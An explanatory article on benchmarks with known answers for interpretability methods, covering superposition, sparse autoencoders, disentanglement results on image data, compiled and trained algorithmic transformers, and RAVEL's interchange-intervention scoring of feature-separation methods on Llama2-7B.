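# Benchmarks with known answers for interpretability methods: RAVEL, SAGE and the evaluation of sparse autoencoders

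## Features, sparse autoencoders and the missing correct answers

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Much of the work on language models assumes that those numbers encode concepts, such as a country, a language or the tone of a sentence, and researchers have built several methods for finding them. These methods are hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts that a given model represents. Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem by testing a method in a setting where researchers know what it should find. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes its answers from facts about cities, people and other entities. SAGE, a later benchmark, derives them automatically from a task that the model performs, and other researchers generate artificial data so that they can choose the answers themselves.

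### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes vectors (lists of numbers) layer by layer, then predicts the next token. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one place for one token. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. In Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 4,096 entries.

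Each layer also contains a block of simple units called neurons. Interpretability would be easiest if each concept had its own neuron, and some neurons in image models come close to this. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron from early work on an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

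Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out an explanation that much later research adopted. They start from features, the properties of an input that a model represents, and treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. When a feature is present, the activation contains some multiple of its direction; when several are present, their contributions add up. This is the linear representation hypothesis. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on say how strongly each feature is present, an activation a is roughly

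a ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen".

The meaning of "feature" is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not insist on it. People who disagree about what counts as a feature will also disagree about what a method should find, which is partly why a method's results are hard to check.

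A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others.

Superposition works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three features in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the feature along w₁ is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Taking the dot product with each direction gives 2, −1 and −1, where the two negative numbers are interference. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero,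 removes them and leaves the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If the features along w₁ and w₂ are both present with strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three features are equally strong, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

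In this example the first entry of the activation changes whenever any of the three features appears, as a polysemantic neuron would. But polysemantic neurons do not imply that feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that when two features at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions still do not overlap.

In the autumn of 2026, researchers began to dispute how common polysemantic neurons are. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately, and argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. A companion paper on another Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found one dominant role for most neurons,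 though some were genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. These results weaken the case for abandoning neurons. They are less relevant to the residual stream, where researchers still have to find the meaningful directions. Its individual entries have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model.

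### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the features that a model stores in superposition. It is a second, smaller network, trained without labels on a large collection of the model's activations. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large set, called its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) defines the aim as a dictionary that contains, for every true feature of the network, a direction approximately equal to it.

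The SAE has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Ua + b)

â = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation a by a learned matrix U, adds learned numbers b, and applies a function σ, such as a ReLU, that sets many of the results to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The decoder multiplies every latent by its own direction, which is a column of the matrix D, and adds these up with a fixed offset c. The result, â, is the reconstruction. In the original recipe, training minimises

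‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the latents. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up for sparsity.

A latent is part of the SAE, and it is an open question whether any given latent matches a feature of the model. The number of latents doesn't show how many features the model has, because the researcher chooses it. Huang and colleagues used 16,384 latents for activations with 4,096 entries. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were in use. They also repeat a warning from the makers of a public collection of SAEs that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

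Researchers report two measurements for almost every SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) computes it as one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average activation gives 0. Allowing more active latents usually raises explained variance, so comparing two SAEs means little unless their L0 is similar.

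The main variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity:

- L1 SAEs use the penalty above, which has the side effect of shrinking latents that ought to be active.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs make that selection across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and zero it below that threshold.
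- Matryoshka SAEs require a small initial group of latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group containing it, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits what remains and subtracting its contribution.

### Why a low loss is not enough

The loss cannot include the true features, since finding them is the reason for training an SAE. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) therefore call the training objective "only a substitute" for the real goal.

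Reconstruction error alone cannot identify the correct features. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument. Any autoencoder's internal coordinates can be scrambled with a reversible transformation that the decoder undoes before decoding. The reconstruction error is unchanged, but a coordinate that stood for speech may now stand for a blend of speech and music. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these scrambled versions, though it can also favour a wrong one.

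Suppose a model has a direction for "dog" and another, at right angles to it, for "golden retriever", and that both features have strength 1 when present. Every golden retriever is a dog, so the second feature never appears without the first. A dictionary with the two true directions uses one latent for a poodle and two for a golden retriever. If the diagonal between the two directions replaces the "golden retriever" direction, reconstruction is still perfect, but a golden retriever needs only one latent and its L1 penalty drops from 2 to about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower for this second dictionary, even though its "dog" latent doesn't activate on golden retrievers and would miss them if used as a dog detector. Researchers call this effect absorption.

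The loss also gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more, but this variation may have little to do with what the model does. Shi and colleagues describe a case where an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, while an SAE trained partly on the model's output used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output.

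Mathematical results guarantee recovery of the true features under particular assumptions, but it is hard to know whether a language model meets them. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Experimental results are no more reassuring, since SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common metrics.

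### What counts as ground truth

A check therefore needs ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the method being tested. Researchers use the term for labels on inputs, causal variables and feature directions, and each supports different conclusions.

Labels are the easiest evidence to obtain. A researcher marks which passages are in French, or looks up the continent of each city, and then checks whether a latent is, for example, active on the French passages and inactive on the rest. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can use the same labels to test whether the information is present. Labels cannot show that the model uses the information. Linear probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights, as Shi and colleagues note, so a probe can succeed on a property that the model's computation doesn't use. A failed linear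 probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. Two rare features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension can be read almost perfectly with a ReLU, but the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each, however rare they become.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, shows the gap between detecting a feature and using it. Single neurons in models of different sizes detected French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Both neurons pass a label-based test, but the larger model's neuron explains very little about how that model handles French.

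A causal variable is a quantity, such as the country of a city, whose value determines the model's output on a task. To test whether part of an activation carries one, researchers use an interchange intervention, in which they run the model on one input while setting that part to the value it has on another. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model first reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records the activation at a chosen place. The model then reads "Paris is in the continent of", which it would normally complete with "Europe", but the researcher replaces the part of the activation thought to hold the continent with its value from the Tokyo run. If the answer becomes "Asia", that part affects the continent. The researcher then makes the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", and "Japanese" would mean that the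 part also carries language. RAVEL scores methods on both checks.

The replacement value should come from a real input, because an arbitrary number could put the model in a state that no text ever produces. A featurizer lets the researcher replace parts other than sets of neurons. It maps the activation to new coordinates, where the researcher can swap one, and then maps the result back for the model to use. An SAE can serve as a featurizer, with its latents as the coordinates, but it reconstructs the activation imperfectly. The larger the reconstruction error, the less the test result applies to the original model.

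Such a test requires more than a correlation. Suppose an activation predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The activation may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode something else that causes the refusal and also affects this activation. Joshi and colleagues stress that observation cannot distinguish these cases, whereas changing the activation and watching the output can. A successful intervention shows only that changing this part of the model is enough to change the output on the tested prompts, and changing another part might work equally well. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

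People also choose the causal variables. Makelov and colleagues concede that a test built on human-chosen attributes may miss a useful dictionary that divides the task differently. And because the test measures behaviour, a method can pass by controlling the output without finding the directions the model uses.

Researchers know the true feature directions only when they construct the data themselves. They choose a direction for each feature, decide how often and how strongly it occurs, and add up the active features to make vectors, which they give to an SAE in place of model activations. They can then measure how closely each learned direction matches a true one, and whether its latent is active when that feature is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis is unlikely to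 work on a language model. An SAE that passes could still fail there, since real features may not be structured like the constructed ones. Some models, for example, appear to place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. Because the artificial vectors feed into no further computation, researchers also can't use them to test which features a model uses by changing a feature and measuring the effect on the output.

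## Earlier tests with known factors: image datasets, toy data and compiled networks

Before anyone trained SAEs on language models, researchers tested image models on data with known answers. They wanted a network to learn, without labels, a separate coordinate for each property that varies across a set of images, such as an object's size or position. They called this goal disentanglement. Nobody can list everything that varies across a collection of photographs, so researchers chose the properties first and generated images by varying them.

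### Images drawn from a list of factors

Each image in *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) shows one white shape on a black background, at 64 by 64 pixels. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, with 6 possible sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Colour is formally a sixth factor, but it is always white. Matthey and colleagues call the dataset a unit test, a programmer's term for a small check on one part of a system.

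Researchers then need a score that compares the learned coordinates with the true factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared six. One of them, the mutual information gap, uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor z, one finds the coordinate with the most mutual information, subtracts the mutual information of the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy H(z), which is the total uncertainty about it:

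gap(z) = (I_best − I_second) / H(z)

The score is the average gap over all factors. Locatello and colleagues computed it from 10,000 images after sorting each coordinate's values into 20 bins.

In dSprites, the three shapes are equally common, so the entropy of shape is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the best coordinate carries 1.5 bits about shape and the second-best carries 0.3, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3)/1.58, or about 0.76. If two coordinates carry 1.5 bits each, the gap is zero. However, the score doesn't penalise a coordinate that mixes factors. A coordinate with a different value for every combination of shape and size could have the maximum gap of 1 for both factors.

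Modularity, another of the six scores, checks whether each coordinate depends on only one factor. It was the only score that did not correlate with the others. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports systematic differences between the scores. Researchers who had a complete list of factors still had to decide what counted as finding them.

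### The rotation argument

Locatello and colleagues also proved that disentanglement without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the method and the data. Their argument is easiest to follow with two independent factors, such as an object's position z₁ and its size z₂, that each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).

1. Plot each image as a point, with position on one axis and size on the other. The points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.
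2. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Because the cloud is round, u and v are also independent and standard normal.
3. Build a second image generator that picks u and v at random, rotates them back to get z₁ and z₂, and draws the corresponding picture. It produces the same images as the first generator, equally often.
4. A method that sees only the images cannot tell which generator made them. If it finds position and size, it has disentangled the factors of the first generator. For the second generator it has failed, since changing u alone changes both of its coordinates.

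For other distributions, the proof transforms each factor separately into a standard normal, rotates the result, and then reverses the transformation. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, and they give infinitely many alternative sets of factors. Choosing position and size is an extra assumption, even if it may seem natural to a person. Locatello and colleagues call such assumptions inductive biases. A method needs them to select one solution, and the data must be of a kind for which that solution is correct.

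The theorem covers arbitrary data, so methods might still do well on the data people care about. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six settings of each method's main parameter, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few noisy coordinates (ten in this study) and reconstructs the image from them.

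The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A bad setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one. Scores computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Choosing a setting on one labelled dataset and using it on another also helped little. The result matched or beat a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the dataset stayed the same. Anyone choosing settings for an SAE on a language model faces the same difficulty, without a labelled dataset of true features to start from.

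### What sparsity adds

SAEs rely on the assumption that features are sparse, meaning each is exactly zero on most inputs. The theorem requires factors with a probability density. Features that are often exactly zero don't have one, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

Sparsity also makes the rotation detectable. Suppose two independent features are each active on 5% of inputs, so an average of 0.10 features are active per input. After a 45-degree rotation, both new coordinates are nonzero whenever either feature is active, which happens on 9.75% of inputs. The average number of active coordinates rises to 0.195, so a sparsity penalty will favour the original pair.

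SAEs also assume that features combine linearly, as does sparse coding, an older family of methods that *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares with them. The theorem, by contrast, allows any relation between factors and data. Mathematicians had shown decades earlier that one can recover independent sources from linear mixtures if the sources are not normally distributed, but that result does not cover superposition.

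These assumptions are inductive biases too, and they help only if a model's features meet them. Sparsity alone is not enough, as the example of dogs and golden retrievers showed.

### Toy activations

Elhage and colleagues had no list of real features to work from, so they generated artificial ones for their study of superposition. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network squeezes the list of n feature values, x, into m dimensions and tries to recover it:

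h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the network's direction for feature i, so researchers can read the true directions from the weights. The training loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance that the researchers choose. The experiments used 5 features in 2 dimensions, 20 in 5, 80 in 20, and 400 in 30.

In the smallest version, when all five features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Researchers still use this model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance and examines the intermediate case, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions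 but still drops some.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise in a trained network. In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested a way to undo it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated the activations directly instead of taking them from a small network, using 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features. Each vector had about five active features on average, each with a random strength. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

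They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on about 15 million of these vectors. To measure recovery, they found the most similar learned direction for each true one and averaged the results:

MMCS = average over true directions f of the largest cos(f, d) among learned directions d

MMCS stands for mean max cosine similarity. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

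The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, although the researchers had thought it might reconstruct the vectors well and still miss the features. With 512 latents, recovery succeeded for penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3. With the penalty fixed at 0.1, it succeeded for dictionaries one to eight times the true size. When the penalty was too low, the SAE reconstructed the vectors well but recovered the directions poorly, so reconstruction error could not have revealed the failure.

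MMCS is lenient because it doesn't penalize surplus latents, including duplicates, or two true features sharing one learned direction. It can also be high despite absorption. In the wrong dictionary from the dog example, "dog" has a perfect match and the closest direction to "golden retriever" is the diagonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the average is still about 0.85.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. They did not know the model's true feature directions, so they looked for patterns that had accompanied good recovery in the toy data. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Dictionaries that have found the true features should resemble one another, while those that have not can be wrong in many different ways. The language model's patterns looked quite different from those of the toy data,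 and the researchers could not tell whether they had found its features. They very tentatively estimated that the model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number because many readers had given it too much weight.

The resemblance was closer in *Minor sparse coding update*, an early 2023 follow-up by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. The follow-up packed 512 features into 64 dimensions. It also shrank the language model's residual stream from 256 entries to 16, so the better match is evidence about a tiny model.

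SAEs did worse in other toy experiments. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that SAEs learned directions for combinations of features instead of the features themselves, whatever the learning rate or sparsity penalty. The problem largely remained even when 75% of the training examples contained only one true feature. Success on toy data evidently depends on how researchers build the data, which is one motive for the larger synthetic datasets that came later.

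### Networks built around a known algorithm

Toy activations have known directions but no computation that uses them. Other tests start from a known computation and suit methods that look for circuits, which are the model components and connections that carry out a task.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. One of their programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer writes a 1 at every x and a 0 elsewhere. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, then averages these values over the positions so far. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the 1s and 0s, and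 one holds the fraction.

This layout makes the network easy to read but very unlike a trained one. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, orthogonal to all the others, throughout the network. Most of the weights and activations are zero. There is no superposition, so an SAE has no overlapping features to separate.

Lindner and colleagues tried to add superposition by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. With 8, the compression mostly kept the important variables in their own dimensions, dropped unnecessary inputs, and made the position variables overlap. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It had begun to store each token's target position as a single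 number, whereas the compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible position, so the original program no longer described the network exactly.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary transformers to follow a given algorithm. Their collection has 86 small models, 85 of them based on programs like Tracr's. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they applied interchange interventions to the algorithm and the network together, and penalised the network when the two outputs differed.

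That penalty does not stop components with no assigned step from contributing to the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of these components and penalise any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both checks on every validation example.

The resulting weights have a distribution much closer to that of normally trained transformers than Tracr's do. But the comparison is with small transformers trained on the same algorithmic tasks, and some differences remain, such as the models' very small gradients. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, a cruder intervention than the swaps used in training, components outside the circuit also affected the output. They accept that the circuits may not be an entirely accurate ground truth, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

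InterpBench nevertheless showed a difference between two methods that earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found about equally good. ACDC tests each connection by intervening on it and discards those that make little difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which components it can remove. On InterpBench's 16 main models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). The small gradients may explain part of the difference, in which case some of ACDC's advantage comes from how Gupta and colleagues trained the models.

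Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate SAEs. Each model performs a single task and has too few features for a meaningful test. The known answers specify which heads and layers matter, but not the directions inside them. They suggest assigning steps to parts of the activation space and training each model on many circuits, which would make such a test possible.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will compile a full language model, and regard success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar". The tests on images, toy vectors and algorithmic transformers do not cover large models trained on text. Nobody chose the features or algorithms of such a model, so known answers have to come from facts about its input text or from the tasks it performs.

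## How RAVEL tests whether a method can separate attributes

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) takes its known answers from facts that a language model has already learned. Huang and colleagues released it in February 2024 and revised it that August. A model that correctly completes sentences about Paris must have information about the city's country, continent and language somewhere in its activations. RAVEL tests whether a method can find the part that holds one of these attributes without the others. Researchers had already studied the same disentanglement problem with images they generated from independent factors. A language model's knowledge was not built from independent factors, and the model may not store the attributes separately at all.

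### Entities, attributes and prompts

The dataset covers five types of entity and 23 attributes.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
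| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone is a good clue to its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are less closely related, though both are numbers. The attributes also differ in how many values they can take. There are 2 textures, 6 continents and 158 countries, and each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

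Most of the correct values come from public sources, such as a list of cities with their time zones, the Nobel Prize website and a pronunciation dictionary. For the gender bias of an occupation, the researchers instead checked whether the model used pronouns consistently across several prompts, so the "correct" value comes from the model's own outputs.

Attribute prompts end where the model should supply a value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some include solved examples, and some imitate JSON, a common data format. Entity prompts are fragments of Wikipedia that mention an entity without asking about it. In an example from the code that Huang and colleagues published, the model has to complete "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in". The replacement values come from a run on the fragment "in what is now southern Vancouver". If the researcher swaps the part that should hold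 the country, the right answer becomes "Canada". If the swapped part should hold some other attribute, the right answer is still "Japan". The fragment never mentions Canada, so the model has to supply the country from memory. (The original sentence continued with "Island", but the model hasn't read that word when it processes "Vancouver".)

RAVEL splits its data into training, development and test sets (50%, 25% and 25%) in two ways. The Entity setting splits the entities, so a method trained on Paris and Tokyo might be tested on Toronto. The Context setting splits the prompt templates and uses the same entities in all three sets.

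Testing where a model stores a fact makes sense only if the model knows the fact. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate, which left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities. They counted a latitude or longitude as correct if it was within 2 degrees of the true value, and judged definitions and job duties by hand. After this filter, the model's average accuracy is 97.1% for cities, 96.4% for occupations, 95.1% for verbs, and 94.3% for both laureates and physical objects.

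### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Suppose a method proposes that a part F of the activation holds attribute A. Call the entity in the prompt E and the entity that supplies the replacement value E′. After an interchange intervention on F, the model should give the value of A for E′ and the value of every other attribute for E:

Cause(A) = share of prompts about A on which the model now gives the value for E′

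Iso(A) = average, over every other attribute B, of the share of prompts about B on which the model still gives the value for E

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

The score for an entity type is the average over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

Suppose a researcher swaps a proposed continent feature from Tokyo into Paris on 100 prompts about each attribute, with the following invented results. On the continent prompts, the model answers "Asia" 70 times, so Cause is 0.70. It still gives the correct country and time zone for Paris 60 times each, the language 90 times, and the latitude and longitude 95 times each. That makes 400 unchanged answers out of 500, so Iso is 0.80 and Disentangle is 0.75.

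Because Iso is an average, it can be high despite a serious failure on one attribute. If the swap had changed the time zone every time and nothing else, Iso would still have been 0.80.

### Why doing nothing scores about 50%

Now suppose a method proposes an empty part, so that the intervention changes nothing.

1. On prompts about A, the model gives its usual answer for E. This counts as a success only if E and E′ happen to share a value, as Paris and Rome share a continent. Let s be the share of such pairs. Then Cause is s.
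2. On prompts about the other attributes, the model also gives its usual answer, which is what Iso rewards. If the model's accuracy is p, Iso is p.
3. Disentangle is therefore (s + p)/2.

If no pairs share a value and the model is always right, the score is exactly 50%. With Llama2-7B's accuracies, the score is between 47% and 49% for each entity type and 47.7% on average. Pairs that share a value would raise it.

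A swap that replaced everything the model knows about Paris with what it knows about Tokyo would also average 50%, with a Cause score of 1 and an Iso score of 0. So would doing nothing on half the prompts and replacing everything on the other half. Only a score clearly above 50% is therefore evidence that a method separates attributes.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example from a later model, Llama3-8B. One variant of the paper's method had Iso scores between 94.7% and 99.3% but Cause scores between 2.0% and 21.6%. It hardly changed any answers, yet its overall Disentangle score was 54.8%.

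### Methods that choose features without testing them

A method tested on RAVEL must supply a featurizer and specify which of its coordinates belong to each attribute. The evaluation then copies the chosen coordinates from E′ to E. Huang and colleagues did this in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, such as the "is" in "Paris". A language model processes text from left to right, so this is the first token at which the residual stream can contain information about the whole name.

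For most of the methods, the featurizer is a rotation and the chosen coordinates span a subspace. If the rows of a matrix W are k directions at right angles, each of length 1, the new activation is

a_new = (I − WᵀW) a_E + WᵀW a_E′

Multiplying an activation by WᵀW keeps only its component in the subspace. The formula takes this component from E′ and the rest from E.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on through all 4,096 dimensions. PCA uses no labels, so it does not match these directions, called components, to attributes. To select components for an attribute, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components, with a penalty that pushed many weights to zero, and kept those whose weights stayed above a threshold.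 These were mostly the highest-variance components, and for most attributes PCA scored best with the largest selection the researchers tried. Swapping that many high-variance components comes close to replacing the whole activation.

The SAE needed the same extra step, in which a classifier selected among its latents. Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, each mentioning an entity from the training set.

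Their adversarial probe, RLAP, comes from research on removing a concept from a representation. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, framed the removal as a game. One side deletes k directions from the activations, and the other trains a linear classifier θ to predict the concept from what remains:

min over θ, max over W, of Σ CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)a, A_E)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct answer gets a high probability. The classifier is trained to minimize this loss, while the deletion is chosen to maximize it, so after a successful deletion a linear classifier can't recover the concept from what remains. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by removing gender from word vectors. RAVEL instead keeps the deleted directions and uses them as the feature.

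RLAP uses attribute labels to learn its directions, while PCA and the SAE use them only to choose among directions they have already learned. All three do this without data on how a swap changes the model's answer, which is measured only in the evaluation.

### Methods that learn from the swap

Differential binary masking (DBM) works with the original 4,096 entries of the activation and learns which ones to swap. Each entry i has a learned number mᵢ, and during training its new value is a blend:

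a_new,i = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) a_E,i + σ(mᵢ/T) a_E′,i

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Gradually lowering T pushes each blended entry towards coming entirely from E or entirely from E′. The loss is small when the model gives the answer for E′, and it includes a penalty for swapping many entries. DBM can choose only whole entries, which is a serious restriction in the residual stream, where individual entries have no special status.

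Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes that restriction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a network that has two hidden neurons and decides whether two inputs are both true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the network computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

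output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The inputs (1, 1) give 0.08, and the other three combinations give negative numbers.

A researcher might guess that h₁ holds x₁. To test this, she runs the network on (0, 1), where the neurons are (−0.34, 0.94), and sets h₁ to 0.60, its value for (1, 1). If the guess were right, the network would behave as if both inputs were true. But its output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

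The neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, the first coordinate is x₁. Swapping that coordinate and reapplying the rotation gives neurons of (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which means "true". The network does keep x₁ separate, but along a direction that involves both neurons.

In a language model nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it. It leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts the directions in W to minimise

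L_Cause = CE(answer after the swap on a prompt about A, value for E′)

A researcher using plain DAS must choose the number of directions, k, by hand, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns k. Huang and colleagues tried k values of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, and used the one that scored best on the development set.

This loss contains nothing about the other attributes. If swapping the city's whole identity produces the right continent, DAS has no reason to find anything smaller. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed multi-task DAS, or MDAS, which adds a term for every other attribute B:

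L_Iso(B) = CE(answer after the swap on a prompt about B, value for E)

L_MDAS = L_Cause + average of L_Iso(B) over the other attributes

They added the same terms to DBM to get multi-task DBM (MDBM). MDAS is still in use. For example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies it to city languages in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues tested the residual stream at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or less means little. The score for no change in the table of Disentangle scores below is the one calculated above from the model's accuracy.

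| Method | Training signal | Entity (%) | Context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (calculated) | none | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| PCA | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | results of swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | results of swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | results of swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | results of swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

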